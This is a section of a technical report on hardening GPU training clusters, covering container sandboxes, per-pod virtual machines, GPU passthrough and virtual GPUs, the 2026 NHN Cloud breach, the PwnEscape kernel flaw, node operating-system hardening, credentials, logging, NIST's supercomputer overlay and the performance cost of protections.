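Unprivileged containers reduce what an attacker gains from an escape. In a "rootless" arrangement, the container software runs under an ordinary account on the host, so any hook it starts has only that account's rights. An escape then exposes the account's files instead of the whole server, unless the attacker can also exploit a flaw in the kernel or driver. Running only the tenant's program as an ordinary user inside the container is not enough, because the dangerous hook still runs as root before that program starts.

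CUDA jobs can run in rootless containers, but an ordinary account normally cannot set the control-group rules for devices, so the operator loses one of the layers that restrict a container to its assigned GPUs. This matters less if one tenant has all the GPUs in the server.

A system call is a program's request to the kernel. A filter that rejects the calls a job should not need can prevent the job from exploiting many kernel flaws. It does not prevent exploitation of the toolkit flaws, because the hook is a host program and the container's filter does not apply to it.

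GPU jobs also limit how strict the filter can be. Programs send commands to the driver mainly through one system call, ioctl, so blocking it stops the GPU from working. A filter can allow only certain ioctl commands, but someone then has to find out which ones each driver version needs, and omitting a needed command disables GPU features. Neither rootless containers nor filters change the GPU's calculations, so their effect on training speed should be small, though this is inferred rather than measured.

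### gVisor

gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program called the Sentry. It answers the container's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the real kernel, with a filter to enforce the limit. A tenant who wants to exploit a flaw in Linux therefore usually cannot reach the faulty code. gVisor gives the example of CVE-2022-0185, a flaw in how Linux handled certain calls, which the Sentry handles with its own code.

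gVisor copies the GPU commands it supports to the host's NVIDIA driver with little further checking. It blocks all other GPU commands, so a tenant cannot exploit flaws in those, but can still exploit flaws in the supported ones. gVisor also does not check the memory buffers that the GPU accesses directly. Its developers therefore tell operators to keep the NVIDIA driver up to date with or without gVisor.

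Each gVisor release works only with particular driver versions, so an operator who needs an urgent driver fix may have to wait for gVisor to support it. gVisor also leaves out the device files that mainly serve Multi-Instance GPU, NVIDIA's method of dividing one GPU among several users, and it may not work with GPUs on Kubernetes services other than Google's. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) notes that gVisor runs fewer programs than Docker because it does not implement every system call.

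gVisor did not stop the 2024 toolkit flaw. In early 2026 its documentation still supported only the toolkit's older hook, which runs on the host outside the Sentry. Wiz confirmed that a malicious image could mount host files in a gVisor container, although on some Linux distributions the next step, taking over Docker, needed changes. A proposed update, *feat(nvproxy): support nvidia-container-runtime csv mode*, would let gVisor work without that hook.

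The developers call the overhead "negligible" for GPU work but give no figures. Other measurements come from programs that do not use a GPU. gVisor (2021) reports that at the Chinese company Ant, where engineers had worked to remove bottlenecks, 70% of applications had less than 1% overhead and another 25% had less than 3%. *Caging the Agents* (2026) reports that gVisor slowed sequential file reads by about 20 to 40% for AI agents in healthcare and added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection. Slower reads would delay a training job that waits for its disks, but might not affect one that reads its data well ahead of time.

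### A virtual machine for each pod

Kata Containers runs each pod in its own small virtual machine, so the dangerous step, connecting the container to the GPU, can happen there instead of on the host. It attaches the GPU as the virtual machine starts. According to Kata Containers, software inside the virtual machine then loads NVIDIA's driver, writes the CDI list and connects the container to the GPU. A tenant who exploits a flaw in this process therefore takes over only that pod's virtual machine.

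NVIDIA's *Deploy with Kata Containers* requires administrators to remove the GPU driver from the host. This protects the host's kernel from driver flaws, which gVisor cannot fully do, but the server then cannot run ordinary GPU containers at the same time. NVIDIA also requires all the GPUs in a server to go to one Kata virtual machine, and it does not support vGPU, its software for sharing one GPU among several virtual machines. These rules could leave expensive GPUs idle when jobs are small, but a large training job normally takes whole servers anyway.

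Kata was much less useful for training until recently. An earlier version of NVIDIA's instructions, *GPU Operator with Kata Containers*, allowed only one GPU per container. The current software can pass through eight GPUs and the switches that connect them. Training also needs a fast path from each GPU to its network card, which drivers find using the server's hardware layout. Superuser, a publication about open infrastructure software, reports that Kata can copy this layout into the virtual machine and supports RDMA directly to GPU memory.

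The best measurements of the slowdown come from a conventional virtual machine, which receives its GPUs in the same way. In *MaLV-OS*, Bitchebe and Balmau (2025) trained three kinds of model on a server with eight older V100 GPUs, with and without a virtual machine. Both set-ups had the same number of processors and amount of memory. Training took 13% longer on average in the virtual machine. An image model trained on all eight GPUs slowed the most, taking 37% longer because the processors had to prepare a lot of data for it.

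The extra time came mainly from work done on the CPUs. Language-model developers usually prepare their text before training starts, so they should lose less time. But Bitchebe and Balmau expect a bigger gap with newer GPUs, which finish their work sooner and then wait for the CPUs. The virtual machine also read its data through a folder shared with the host, which could have slowed it further.

Careful configuration can recover some of the loss. *Performance analysis of mdx II* (2025) compares a Japanese research cloud with a supercomputer that has the same processors. Arithmetic ran at almost full speed in the cloud's virtual machine, but memory throughput was 22% lower, partly because the cloud did not tie each virtual processor to a physical one. Hivenet's *GPU VM vs bare metal* reports no loss when eight GPUs exchanged results inside one server, with 19.34 gigabytes per second in a virtual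 machine and 19.25 without one. Hivenet sells such virtual machines, and its test used consumer graphics cards and did not involve the network between servers.

Edera's *Faster Than runc* reports that Kata adds overheads of 4% on processor work and 12 to 16% on disk access, compared with 13% on processor work for gVisor. Edera sells a competing product, and these were not GPU tests. Kata containers take longer to start than Docker containers, but this delay occurs only once in a job that runs for days. An operator choosing between them for training should therefore time a real job, including its data loading and checkpoints, because a test of GPU arithmetic alone would miss most of the overhead.

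## The NHN Cloud breach and the limits of virtual machines

Operators who distrust containers usually put a virtual machine around them. In late 2026, an attacker reached the layer beneath the virtual machines at NHN Cloud, one of South Korea's largest cloud providers, which runs the country's National AI Data Center in Gwangju. The centre opened in October 2023 and does AI work for about 200 institutions and companies, according to *Hackers Breach South Korea's National AI Data Center* (Faisal, 2026). NHN Cloud disclosed the breach on 6 December and is still investigating, so the public account has large gaps.

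### From a container to the hypervisors

The first known attempt came at 5:25 a.m. on 29 November. NHN Cloud said the attacker exploited a flaw in an NVIDIA GPU driver to break into a container at Gwangju, according to *NHN클라우드 광주 데이터센터 해킹…“피해 규모 조사 중”* (이, 2026), a report in the Korean newspaper Herald Business. NHN Cloud later found malware on some of its hypervisors and signs that some customers' virtual machines on those hypervisors had communicated with outside addresses.

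NHN Cloud blocked two internet addresses, isolated the servers the attacker had used and revoked access rights it believed the attacker had stolen. NHN Cloud also disabled the programming interface of a compromised management tool, according to ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026). The company asked customers to search their logs from 29 November onward for the two addresses.

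At that point, NHN Cloud had not confirmed any leak of personal data, but on 8 December NHN Payco, a payment company in the same group, announced one. 이 (2026), in *NHN페이코 해킹에 개인정보 570만건 유출…"결제정보는 미포함"(종합)*, reported for the news agency Yonhap that the leak included the records of about 5.7 million users and 360,000 merchants. The data left Payco's servers between about 2 and 6 p.m. on 5 December, more than six days after the first attempt. Payco says the attacker used a software flaw to gain administrator rights and then installed malware in the layer that manages the servers. Yonhap traces the leak to the NHN Cloud breach, and both companies say the attack began at the same minute.

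The attacker took users' names, addresses, phone numbers and account numbers in encrypted form, and Payco has found no sign that the keys leaked. Payco had not encrypted dates of birth, sex or nationality. Keeping the keys out of the attacker's reach seems to have limited the damage. A laboratory could protect its stored checkpoints in the same way, but not the weights that a running job is using, unless the hardware encrypts the virtual machine's memory.

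### What NHN Cloud has not explained

NHN Cloud has not identified the flaw or the driver version. KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* calls this the main thing administrators elsewhere should know. NVIDIA disclosed five high-severity flaws in its display driver on 30 September, 60 days before the first attempt. Most could let an attacker run code and gain privileges, but nobody has established a link between them and the Gwangju breach.

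Installing NVIDIA's September updates would probably have blocked this route if the attacker used one of those five flaws. If the attacker used a flaw unknown to NVIDIA, even a fully updated cluster would have been vulnerable, and only the design of the system around the driver could have contained the attack.

It is also unclear how the attacker gained the access needed to exploit a driver flaw. Such flaws cannot normally be exploited directly from the internet. Quarkslab, a French security company, found two in NVIDIA's Linux driver that an unprivileged program could exploit, but only if it was already running on the machine. The attacker at Gwangju therefore probably gained access some other way first, perhaps through a customer's account or a vulnerable program in the container.

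The attacker's next step, from the container to the hypervisors, matters most for judging virtual machines. If the container ran directly on a host, sharing the hypervisor's kernel, the driver flaw alone could have been enough, without an escape from a virtual machine. If the container ran inside a virtual machine, the attacker needed a way through the host's software or access to the management tool. The attacker may have used the compromised tool to reach the hypervisors, or the other way around. The breach shows that a cloud can lose control of its hypervisors, but it is not yet evidence that a tenant broke out of a virtual machine.

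None of these reports mentions stolen models or training data. But Faisal reports that NHN Cloud acknowledged that the contents of services on the affected customer machines were exposed, and at an AI data centre those contents could include models.

### How a virtual machine gets a GPU

The two common ways to give a virtual machine a GPU put NVIDIA's software in different places. In the first, called passthrough, the hypervisor assigns a whole GPU to one virtual machine. The host replaces its own GPU driver with a small placeholder driver. The hypervisor then exposes the GPU's controls to the virtual machine, where the guest operating system loads NVIDIA's driver and sends commands directly to the GPU.

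A GPU copies data to and from the server's main memory by itself, using addresses that its driver supplies. Without another safeguard, a malicious tenant with direct control of the GPU could supply an address that belongs to the hypervisor or another virtual machine, and the GPU would read or overwrite that memory.

The input–output memory management unit (IOMMU) prevents this. It is a circuit between the devices and main memory that uses a table to translate the addresses devices request. The hypervisor controls the table and lists only memory that belongs to the GPU's own virtual machine. For example, if the GPU requests page 500 of the guest's memory, the IOMMU might translate this to page 90,500 of the server's physical memory. If the table has no entry for a page, the IOMMU blocks the request.

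The IOMMU can only check traffic that passes through it, and two devices behind the same switch on the motherboard may be able to exchange data while bypassing it. Linux therefore groups devices that it cannot reliably separate, and the operator should give a whole group to one virtual machine. Training makes isolating devices harder because GPUs and network cards work fastest when they exchange data directly. Some devices can also look up addresses in advance and mark later requests as already translated. The IOMMU normally accepts that mark, so the protection then depends partly on the device's firmware.

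The second method gives each virtual machine a virtual GPU, which is a share of a physical one. NVIDIA's Virtual GPU Manager runs on the host alongside a host driver and divides the physical GPU among several virtual machines. Each guest also loads its own driver. Much of the guest's computation goes straight to the GPU, but the manager handles requests to set up and configure the virtual GPU. The manager therefore has to interpret messages from tenants while running with high privileges on the host.

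NVIDIA has fixed flaws in this manager. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23284* (2025) describes one that could let a malicious guest make the manager write past the end of a fixed area of memory. This can overwrite data that determines what the manager does next, so the guest might be able to run its own code there. The record lists no known exploitation.

eSecurity Planet's *Nvidia GPU Driver Flaws Enable Privilege Escalation Across Platforms* covers two more flaws that show why location matters. CVE-2025-33219 is in NVIDIA's Linux kernel module, so the damage depends on whose kernel has loaded it. CVE-2025-33220 is in the Virtual GPU Manager and could let a guest compromise the hypervisor.

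| Arrangement | Where NVIDIA's driver runs | What a flaw can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Container directly on the host | The host's kernel | The host and everything running on it |
| Virtual machine with passthrough | The guest's kernel | That virtual machine; reaching the host takes another flaw |
| Virtual machine with a virtual GPU | The guest's kernel and the host, which also runs the manager | One virtual machine if the flaw is in the guest; the host and all its virtual machines if a guest can exploit the host's software |

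ThreatRoundup concludes that GPU customers share a card through a driver on the host. This is true of virtual GPUs and of containers that share a card, but not of passthrough. A customer should therefore ask a provider which arrangement it uses and how promptly it updates its drivers.

### PwnEscape

Tenants still depend on the host's kernel even when the host has no GPU driver. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) describes a flaw in that kernel's networking code. Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai found it during a challenge set by Vercel, which hosts web applications and sells sandboxes for running code. Each sandbox is a small virtual machine.

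The host's kernel handles the network packets these virtual machines send. Each packet can carry information about where its checksum, a number used to detect errors, belongs. The kernel did not check this information carefully enough, so a guest could exploit the mistake with specially made packets.

On Vercel's live service, each packet a guest sent could return about 32 bytes of the host's memory, and the guest could keep sending packets. A common type of encryption key is only 32 bytes long. Vercel confirmed the leak and said that nobody in the challenge had shown they could read a customer's files or secrets.

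Yibelo went further on his own machines, which he had set up to match Vercel's. Two packets could crash a host there and every sandbox on it. He also used the flaw to escape from a virtual machine and take administrator control of the host. He did not claim to have done this on any company's live service. There is much better evidence of how this attack works than there is for the Gwangju attack, but no sign that anyone has used it to harm a real target.

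The kernel's maintainers rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10. Michael Tsirkin of Red Hat wrote a fix that checks the checksum information at five places in the networking code. He described it as an extra layer of defence, not a complete solution, so operators who install it should watch for a later update.

A training cluster may be less exposed to this flaw if each virtual machine has its own network card or sends its packets through a DPU, since those packets can then bypass the host's kernel. An operator has to check every network, because training traffic may go straight to a dedicated card while ordinary traffic, such as downloads and logins, still passes through the host's kernel.

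### When two barriers fail together

Putting a container inside a virtual machine gives an attacker two barriers to break. The chance that both fail is the product of their failure rates only if the failures are independent.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of serious attacks would break the container and 1% would break the virtual machine. Out of 10,000 attacks, 500 would break the container. If the failures are independent, the virtual machine would also fail in 1% of those 500, so five attacks, or 0.05% of the total, would get through both.

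Now suppose the virtual machine has a virtual GPU, and the guest's driver and the host's software contain some of the same faulty code. Of the 100 attacks that break the virtual machine, 80 exploit this code, and all 80 also break the container. About one of the other 20 also breaks the container by coincidence. Each barrier still has the same failure rate on its own, but the combined failure rate is now 0.81%, about 16 times the first estimate.

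The chance that both barriers fail is the chance that the container fails multiplied by the chance that the virtual machine fails *given that the container has failed*. This conditional probability is 1% if the failures are independent, but about 16% with the shared driver code.

With passthrough and no GPU driver on the host, the 80 driver attacks still break the container, but they stop at the guest's kernel. Only 20 attacks break the virtual machine, and if those are independent of the container's failures, one of them gets through both. The extra barrier is the same in both designs, but it is far more useful when it does not depend on the driver.

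Two barriers can also fail together even if they share no code. An attacker skilled enough to break one is more likely to break the other. AI could make such joint failures more likely by giving one attacker expertise in several layers. Yibelo, for example, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as his main reasoning tool and tested its promising ideas himself. An operator who is slow to install updates may also leave both layers vulnerable at the same time.

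Stolen management credentials are worse because they let an attacker bypass both the container and the virtual machine. If 50 of the 10,000 attackers obtain credentials that control the hypervisors, all 50 succeed, and the number of successful attacks in the passthrough example rises from one to 51. Strengthening the virtual machine further would then achieve very little until the operator had secured its credentials.

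### Protecting the host

For large training jobs, the safest of these arrangements is passthrough with no GPU driver on the host, as in NVIDIA's Kata Containers set-up. One drawback is that the operator loses the usual tools for checking the GPUs from the host. It may be able to get temperatures and error reports through the BMC, but otherwise it has to rely on monitoring software inside the guest, which a malicious tenant could alter.

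The rest of the host should be as small as possible. A server that only runs virtual machines does not need compilers, many background services or drivers for devices it does not have. Removing them leaves less to attack and update. pwn.ai judged Vercel's sandboxes to be hardened beyond normal industry standards and found no misconfiguration. PwnEscape still worked because it was in networking code that the host needed.

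Even a minimal host therefore needs prompt updates. Cloud operators can often move a running virtual machine to another server before they restart its host, but passthrough ties the virtual machine to a physical GPU, which usually makes this impossible. A training job may have to save a checkpoint and stop before the restart.

Giving each tenant its own hosts limits the damage if a virtual machine fails to contain an attacker, just as private nodes do for containers. That alone would not have been enough at Gwangju, where the malware reached more than one hypervisor. The attacker must have been able to repeat the break-in or move between hosts.

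Separate management credentials make it harder for an attacker to move between hosts. A hypervisor needs a credential to identify itself to the control plane, but that credential should not let it control other hypervisors. Staff should use different credentials for hosts, storage and customer accounts, and reach the management tools only through a restricted network. The provider that SemiAnalysis found using a single administrator key for every server had none of these protections.

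After the breach, Payco's infrastructure provider fixed the software flaw and replaced its management accounts and credentials. Fixing the flaw alone would not have been enough, because an attacker who had copied a valid credential could have returned without using the flaw again.

Operators also need to notice when these controls fail. *GPU 뚫리면 고객사 서버까지…AI데이터센터 해킹 통로 곳곳에* (한, 2026) quotes Hong Jun-ho, a security professor at Sungshin Women's University, who recommends keeping audit records for each layer and watching for unusual GPU use, changes to administrators' rights, unauthorized computing jobs and data leaving the cluster. With such alerts, the operator would have had more than six days to detect the attacker before Payco's data left. The host should send its records to a separate system immediately and be unable to delete them there, since an attacker who controls a hypervisor can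 erase anything stored on it.

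## Hardening the operating system of a GPU training node

A training node is a server in a cluster, or a virtual machine that fills the same role. The tenant usually hardens the node's guest operating system. Hardening makes it more difficult for an intruder who gets into a job to become root, and limits what the intruder can do as root. Most standard advice for Linux servers also applies, but GPU drivers, fast networks and very long jobs make some of it hard to follow.

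### Building a small, read-only image

Every node starts from an image, a copy of the complete operating system. General-purpose images include compilers, scripting languages and background services that hosts and nodes running containers rarely need. Nodes that administrators update by hand also gradually come to differ, until nobody is sure what each one is running.

Bottlerocket, an open-source Linux system that AWS developed for running containers, leaves most of this out. *docs* (Cressey, 2023), an update to the project's security notes, lists its main protections. Bottlerocket has no shell or scripting languages, and its root file system, which holds the operating system's own programs, is read-only. It keeps the usual settings directory in memory, so changes there disappear when the node restarts.

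Customers can also build their own version of Bottlerocket. AWS's *Build a custom Bottlerocket AMI variant for Amazon EKS* describes how one file fixes the version of each package collection and another records its digest, a short fingerprint of the contents. A build tool assembles the packages into a disk image. Builds after the first take three to five minutes on a 32-core machine. The same inputs always produce the same image, so two people can build it separately and compare results. A difference could reveal tampering on one of the build machines, but a match does not rule out malicious code in the packages. The project supplies these packages already compiled, so an organization that wants to build everything from source has to rebuild them too.

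The drawback is that nobody can install software on a running node. Ordinary Linux packages would not work anyway, because developers have to compile each one specially for Bottlerocket. This should hardly affect training jobs, whose software comes in containers, but engineers who need an extra debugging tool have to run it in a special container or build a new image.

### Checking the software at every start

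An attacker who can write directly to the disk can bypass a read-only setting. Secure Boot helps because the server's firmware blocks startup software that lacks a trusted signature. On Bottlerocket, the firmware checks a small program called shim, and shim checks the boot loader, GRUB. GRUB then checks its own configuration file and the kernel before loading them.

The kernel checks the root file system with dm-verity. When developers build the image, they compute a digest for each block of the disk, then digests of those digests, until only one is left. Changing any block would change that final digest. Bottlerocket's *Chain of Trust* explains that the signed GRUB configuration contains the correct final digest, so an attacker can't replace that digest without the signing key. Without Secure Boot, an attacker with full access to the disk could change both the files and the digests.

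If the kernel detects a change while the node is running, it restarts the node. An attacker or a faulty disk could trigger this restart. A website can usually continue on its other servers, but losing one node normally stops a whole training job, which then has to resume from its last checkpoint.

Many Linux distributions use a version of shim signed by Microsoft, whose signature most servers trust by default. A server that trusts Microsoft's key for this purpose will also start other distributions. Bottlerocket uses its own certificate, so on bare metal an administrator has to add it to the firmware and switch off the older boot mode. Cressey also advises setting a password on the firmware menu, because anyone who can open it could turn Secure Boot off. These checks cover the operating system but not the tenant's containers, and outsiders need hardware attestation to confirm that the checks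 took place.

### Signing the GPU driver

The kernel can load extra pieces of code, called modules, while it runs. NVIDIA's driver includes several, and the fast network needs others. Linux systems with Secure Boot usually block unsigned modules, so a node with an unsigned driver may start normally but be unable to use its GPUs.

Launchpad's *nvidia-driver-550-open fails with secure boot enabled* (2024) records that one driver version had no signed files, so Ubuntu compiled the driver on the user's machine instead. The machine's owner then had to register a signing key, called a Machine Owner Key. This usually means confirming the key on the machine's console during a restart, which is impractical for thousands of nodes.

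Compiling kernel modules on the node can also leave the private signing key there, where an intruder with root access could use it to sign a malicious module. Administrators can avoid this by compiling and signing modules on a separate build server and never copying the private key to the nodes.

Better still, the distributor can sign the driver. NVIDIA reports that Red Hat compiles and signs NVIDIA's open-source modules for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9, so customers who use them do not need to register a key. Canonical, which makes Ubuntu, signs the driver in NVIDIA's DGX OS.

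Google Cloud's Container-Optimized OS goes further by accepting only kernel modules signed with keys that Google has built in. Customers cannot add keys, so an intruder cannot either, but this also prevents customers from using their own version of the driver. The Alps engineers, who repaired NVIDIA's driver themselves, would have had to wait for Google. Google tries to offer the latest version in each driver series so that customers get security fixes quickly, but it does not guarantee how long its compatibility tests will take.

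Modules compiled on the node can also fail during an update. According to NVIDIA's *Known Issues*, upgrading a DGX GB200 system to DGX OS 7.2.1 or later can cause an error when compiling its network software, after which the server cannot start the new kernel. Administrators should therefore try each new image on a few nodes of every hardware type before installing it across the cluster.

### Kernel lockdown

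Root can normally change the running Linux kernel, so an intruder with root could switch off security checks or hide. Kernel lockdown prevents such changes while still allowing drivers to load. The Linux manual page *kernel_lockdown(7)* lists some of the routes that lockdown closes, such as special files that give direct access to the kernel's memory. Lockdown's integrity mode prevents changes to the kernel, and its stricter confidentiality mode also prevents root from reading the kernel's secrets.

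According to Ubuntu's *Kernel protections*, Ubuntu has used integrity mode since version 20.04. Bottlerocket also used it by default in 2023, except in its NVIDIA versions, where the developers turned lockdown off because those versions had to load unsigned modules. Secure Boot still checked the kernel when the node started, but an intruder who gained root could then load a malicious module. The GPU nodes, which were the most likely to hold valuable model weights, therefore had weaker protection than other Bottlerocket nodes.

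This exception conflicts with a security benchmark from the Center for Internet Security (CIS). The CIS rule for Bottlerocket, as reproduced by Tenable, calls for integrity mode and includes a warning that unsigned modules will not load. An administrator who applied it to one of those NVIDIA nodes could pass the check but leave the GPUs unusable. Signing the driver removes the conflict. The default may have changed since 2023, so administrators should check the setting on a running node.

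Lockdown can also break debugging and monitoring tools that read kernel memory or load small programs into the kernel. Engineers should test these tools in advance, because they will need them when a job starts crashing.

### Three operating systems for GPU nodes

Bottlerocket and Container-Optimized OS leave customers few ways to change a running node. DGX OS is closer to an ordinary server operating system. NVIDIA's *DGX OS 7 / Ubuntu 24.04* describes it as a customized Ubuntu with extra drivers and monitoring tools.

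| | Bottlerocket | Container-Optimized OS | DGX OS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root file system | Read-only, with dm-verity | Read-only | Writable, so administrators can install packages |
| GPU driver | Series 580 by default; customers can build an image with series 595 | Installed after the virtual machine starts; customers choose from a supported list | 580.142 in version 7.5.0 |
| Driver signing | Unsigned in 2023 | Google's built-in keys only | Signed by Canonical |
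| GPU hardware | AWS machines that the driver supports | Google's x86 virtual machines | NVIDIA's DGX systems, including Arm models |

Driver support can limit the choice of operating system before security is considered. AWS's G7 machines need driver 595, so the standard Bottlerocket image does not work on them. Container-Optimized OS supports GPUs only on x86 processors, which rules out NVIDIA's Arm-based servers. DGX OS supports those servers, but its administrators have to do more of the hardening themselves.

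Container-Optimized OS lets customers stay on an exact driver version or follow a series and receive its fixes. A team may prefer an exact version during a long training run because a driver change could alter speed or results. Someone then has to watch for security fixes, because the node will not update the driver automatically.

### Restricting programs on a running node

Administrators can reduce the amount of kernel code that ordinary programs could exploit by removing modules for old file systems, unusual network protocols and hardware the node doesn't have. They should first list the modules that a real training job loads, because the module that lets network cards access GPU memory directly can look unnecessary. Without it, training may still run but much more slowly.

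Administrators can also reserve risky kernel features for root. User namespaces, for example, let an ordinary user act as root inside a restricted environment, but they also expose more kernel code to that user. Switching them off would block many attacks, but rootless containers depend on them. Administrators must decide which risk is greater, or allow user namespaces only for the container software. Restricting performance counters is simpler because it mainly affects engineers measuring a job's speed, and administrators can lift the restriction temporarily on a few nodes.

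SELinux and AppArmor add rules that apply even to root. SELinux labels each file and program and specifies which labels can interact, while AppArmor mainly uses file paths. In one Bottlerocket example, the kubelet can write to the container log directory because of its label. Cressey notes that Bottlerocket's policy was mainly meant to stop intruders from making lasting changes, and that protecting containers from one another was still future work.

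GPU containers often fail under these rules at first because they need device files that ordinary containers do not. Many administrators then switch the rules off for the whole container. A narrower exception for the GPU and network devices would let the job run and keep the other restrictions.

### Logins and credentials

Nanos and colleagues found a cluster where a single key opened every server. The cluster also had shared root logins through SSH, the standard program for remote logins. Anyone who steals a shared key can use it until an administrator replaces it everywhere. The logs also record these logins only as "root", so investigators can't tell who logged in.

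To log in with an SSH certificate, an engineer first proves their identity to a central service, using a second factor such as a security key. The service then issues a certificate that names the engineer and expires after a few hours. Each node accepts certificates from this service, so administrators do not have to copy everyone's keys to every node. The node checks the certificate only at login, so its expiry does not interrupt a running job.

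Some training software uses SSH to start processes on other nodes, and it could fail if it has to restart a process after the SSH certificate expires. The scheduler can start these processes instead. The central service that issues certificates also needs very strong protection, because anyone who controls it can issue them for the whole cluster.

Jobs need their own credentials to read training data and save checkpoints. These should be short-lived and give access only to that job's files. Training software has to load each replacement, since a job that reads its credential only once could run for hours and then fail to save a checkpoint because the credential has expired.

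Cloud machines have another source of credentials, the metadata service, which a virtual machine reaches at a special network address. It supplies settings and often temporary credentials for the cloud account. Unless administrators restrict access, any program on the node, including a compromised training job, can usually request these credentials. Giving them short lifetimes does not help much because the job can keep requesting new ones.

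Administrators should give the node's own account very few permissions and block containers from the instance metadata service. AWS can require a session token and limit the service's replies to one network hop, which normally stops replies from reaching a container on its own virtual network. But training containers often share the node's network to get full speed, and the hop limit does not stop those, so they need a separate firewall rule. Blocking the service breaks any job that gets its storage credentials there, so the job needs another source first.

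### Firewalls and logs

Nanos and colleagues found no active firewall on the nodes of that cluster and had to ask the provider what else prevented connections between them. A firewall on each node can reject incoming connections except those from the scheduler, monitoring system, login gateway and other nodes in the same job. An intruder on one node then has fewer ways to attack the rest.

A firewall that allows only a fixed list of ports does not work well for training, because PyTorch and NVIDIA's communication library choose some ports when a job starts. If the firewall blocks one, the job may hang without a clear error. It is more practical for the scheduler to allow all traffic between nodes in the same job and remove the rule when the job ends. A tenant with root access can turn the node's firewall off, and RDMA traffic bypasses it, so the provider still has to separate tenants on the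 network itself.

Each node, like a host, should send its logs to a separate system immediately. The main difficulty is the volume of logs. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025) warn in *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, the draft of NIST SP 800-234, that many nodes in a parallel job may record the same event and that an overflowing log system can cause other failures. Diskless nodes are especially vulnerable because they cannot keep logs locally while the central system is down.

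Guo and colleagues advise operators to log the management zone in the most detail and the computing zone in the least, but consider it especially risky to drop records of privileged actions. Varying the detail by zone is a sensible way to reduce log volume. On a node that holds valuable weights, administrators should at least record logins, uses of root, new kernel modules and changes to security settings. These events are rare during training, so recording them should add little overhead.

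### Taking a node out of service

To retire a node, administrators first remove it from the scheduler and revoke its credentials. They then need to erase its local disks, because even a node with a read-only operating system has writable space for container images, cached data and checkpoints. If they encrypted those disks with a separate key for each tenant, destroying every copy of a tenant's key quickly makes that tenant's data unreadable. They also need to clean the GPU's memory and the server's firmware separately.

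Administrators should also delete old images, which AWS notes remain in a customer's account after the build server is gone. An old image still has a valid signature, so Secure Boot may accept it even if it contains flaws that developers have since fixed. Where the firmware allows, administrators should also revoke trust in boot software with known flaws.

### What NIST changes for supercomputers

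US federal agencies choose their security controls from a general catalogue, with separate baselines for systems where a breach would do limited, serious or severe harm. SP 800-234 adapts the middle baseline for supercomputers. It uses the four zones that Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024), in *High-Performance Computing Security*, set out. The draft kept all 287 controls in the baseline, added one on simultaneous logins, and gave extra advice on 60 of the total. The final version, by Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026), also adapts 60 controls. Much of the advice in the draft makes ordinary office-computer rules workable on a cluster:

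| Ordinary control | Change in the 2025 draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Log out inactive users | Keep users connected to computing nodes while their jobs run | A process may be waiting for another node |
| Encrypt network traffic | Private networks can replace encryption inside the cluster | Encrypting internal traffic may not be practical yet |
| Run only approved software | Users may run their own programs without administrator rights | Researchers change their software constantly |
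| Scan files for malware | Watch running processes instead of repeatedly scanning large shared storage | Scans slow storage, and several nodes may scan the same files |
| Scan every machine for flaws | Scan one of several identical nodes, or one copy of a shared image | The results should be the same |
| Show a legal notice at login | Operators may omit it beyond the access zone | It gets mixed into the job's output |

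The draft also requires a second authentication factor when users enter the system, but lets them move between nodes without another check if they keep the same identity. This suits a research centre whose users broadly trust one another, but is less suitable for a GPU cloud, where one stolen session should not give access to many nodes. Guo and colleagues recognize this limit and suggest that a system with several tenants may need its own overlay.

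CIS benchmarks and the guides from the US Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) specify exactly which settings to use on Ubuntu or Red Hat, whereas the NIST overlay mostly describes what the controls should achieve. An administrator can therefore use a benchmark to build the image and the overlay to justify exceptions. For example, DISA's guides call for legal notices and automatic logouts, but the overlay relaxes both requirements for computing nodes.

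Following general benchmarks can also break AI software in ways the overlay does not cover. These benchmarks commonly recommend blocking programs from running in the temporary directory, where attackers often hide malware. PyTorch's compiler stores newly generated code there by default and then loads it, so a job running directly on the node may fail. Administrators can keep the restriction by giving the compiler a different directory, private to each user.

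### The cost in training time

Most of these measures act when a node starts, someone logs in or a program opens a file, so they should hardly affect the calculations in a training run. Protections against processor flaws can affect performance more continuously. In the Spectre attack, a program makes the processor mispredict the next step and briefly use data the program should not see. The processor discards the result, but traces in its cache can reveal the data. One common protection, retpoline, prevents certain predictions, which can slow down the kernel.

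NVIDIA warns that this protection may reduce performance but does not say by how much. Its *Managing and Customizing TuneD Profiles* nonetheless includes a sample configuration for training large language models that switches off all such protections. NVIDIA's guide to DGX systems on Enterprise Linux 10 also has a section on disabling them for maximum performance.

How much the protections slow training depends on whether the GPUs have to wait for the CPUs. In an invented example, the GPUs need 1,000 milliseconds for each training step, and the CPUs prepare the next batch of data in 600. If the protections make the CPUs 10% slower, they take 660 milliseconds and the GPUs still do not wait. But if the CPUs needed 980 milliseconds without the protections, they would take 1,078 with them, and every step would be 7.8% longer. The slowdown may therefore vary between models, as it did in Bitchebe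 and Balmau's virtual machines, although they did not measure these protections.

Auditing and endpoint agents, programs that watch a computer for signs of an attack, can also delay training because nodes usually have to wait for the slowest one before starting the next step. If an agent had delayed each of the 1,024 servers in the largest Apertus jobs in one step out of a thousand, at random times, at least one server would have been late in about 64% of steps. An agent that has little effect on one server could therefore slow the whole job. Operators can reduce these delays by giving agents their own processor cores, running scans between jobs, and auditing only important events instead of every system call.

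An operator can measure how much each protection slows training by running the same job on the same nodes with and without it. The test should use as many nodes as possible, since a one-node test would miss most of the time that nodes spend waiting for each other.

### Relaxing protections on single-tenant nodes

Operators have a reasonable case for switching off some processor protections when one tenant has the whole node. The protections mainly keep programs from reading data that belongs to other programs or the kernel. If a single team owns all the data and already has root, there may be little to protect. Even a 1% saving would have come to about 60,000 GPU-hours in the Apertus run.

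NVIDIA's *Platform Configuration* recommends another such change, which stops the kernel from automatically filling newly allocated memory with zeroes. The document warns that its settings may affect security. Linux still clears memory before giving it to an ordinary program, so this does not by itself expose one user's old data to the next. But the change removes a safeguard against kernel flaws that leak leftover data. That may be an acceptable risk on a node with one trusted user.

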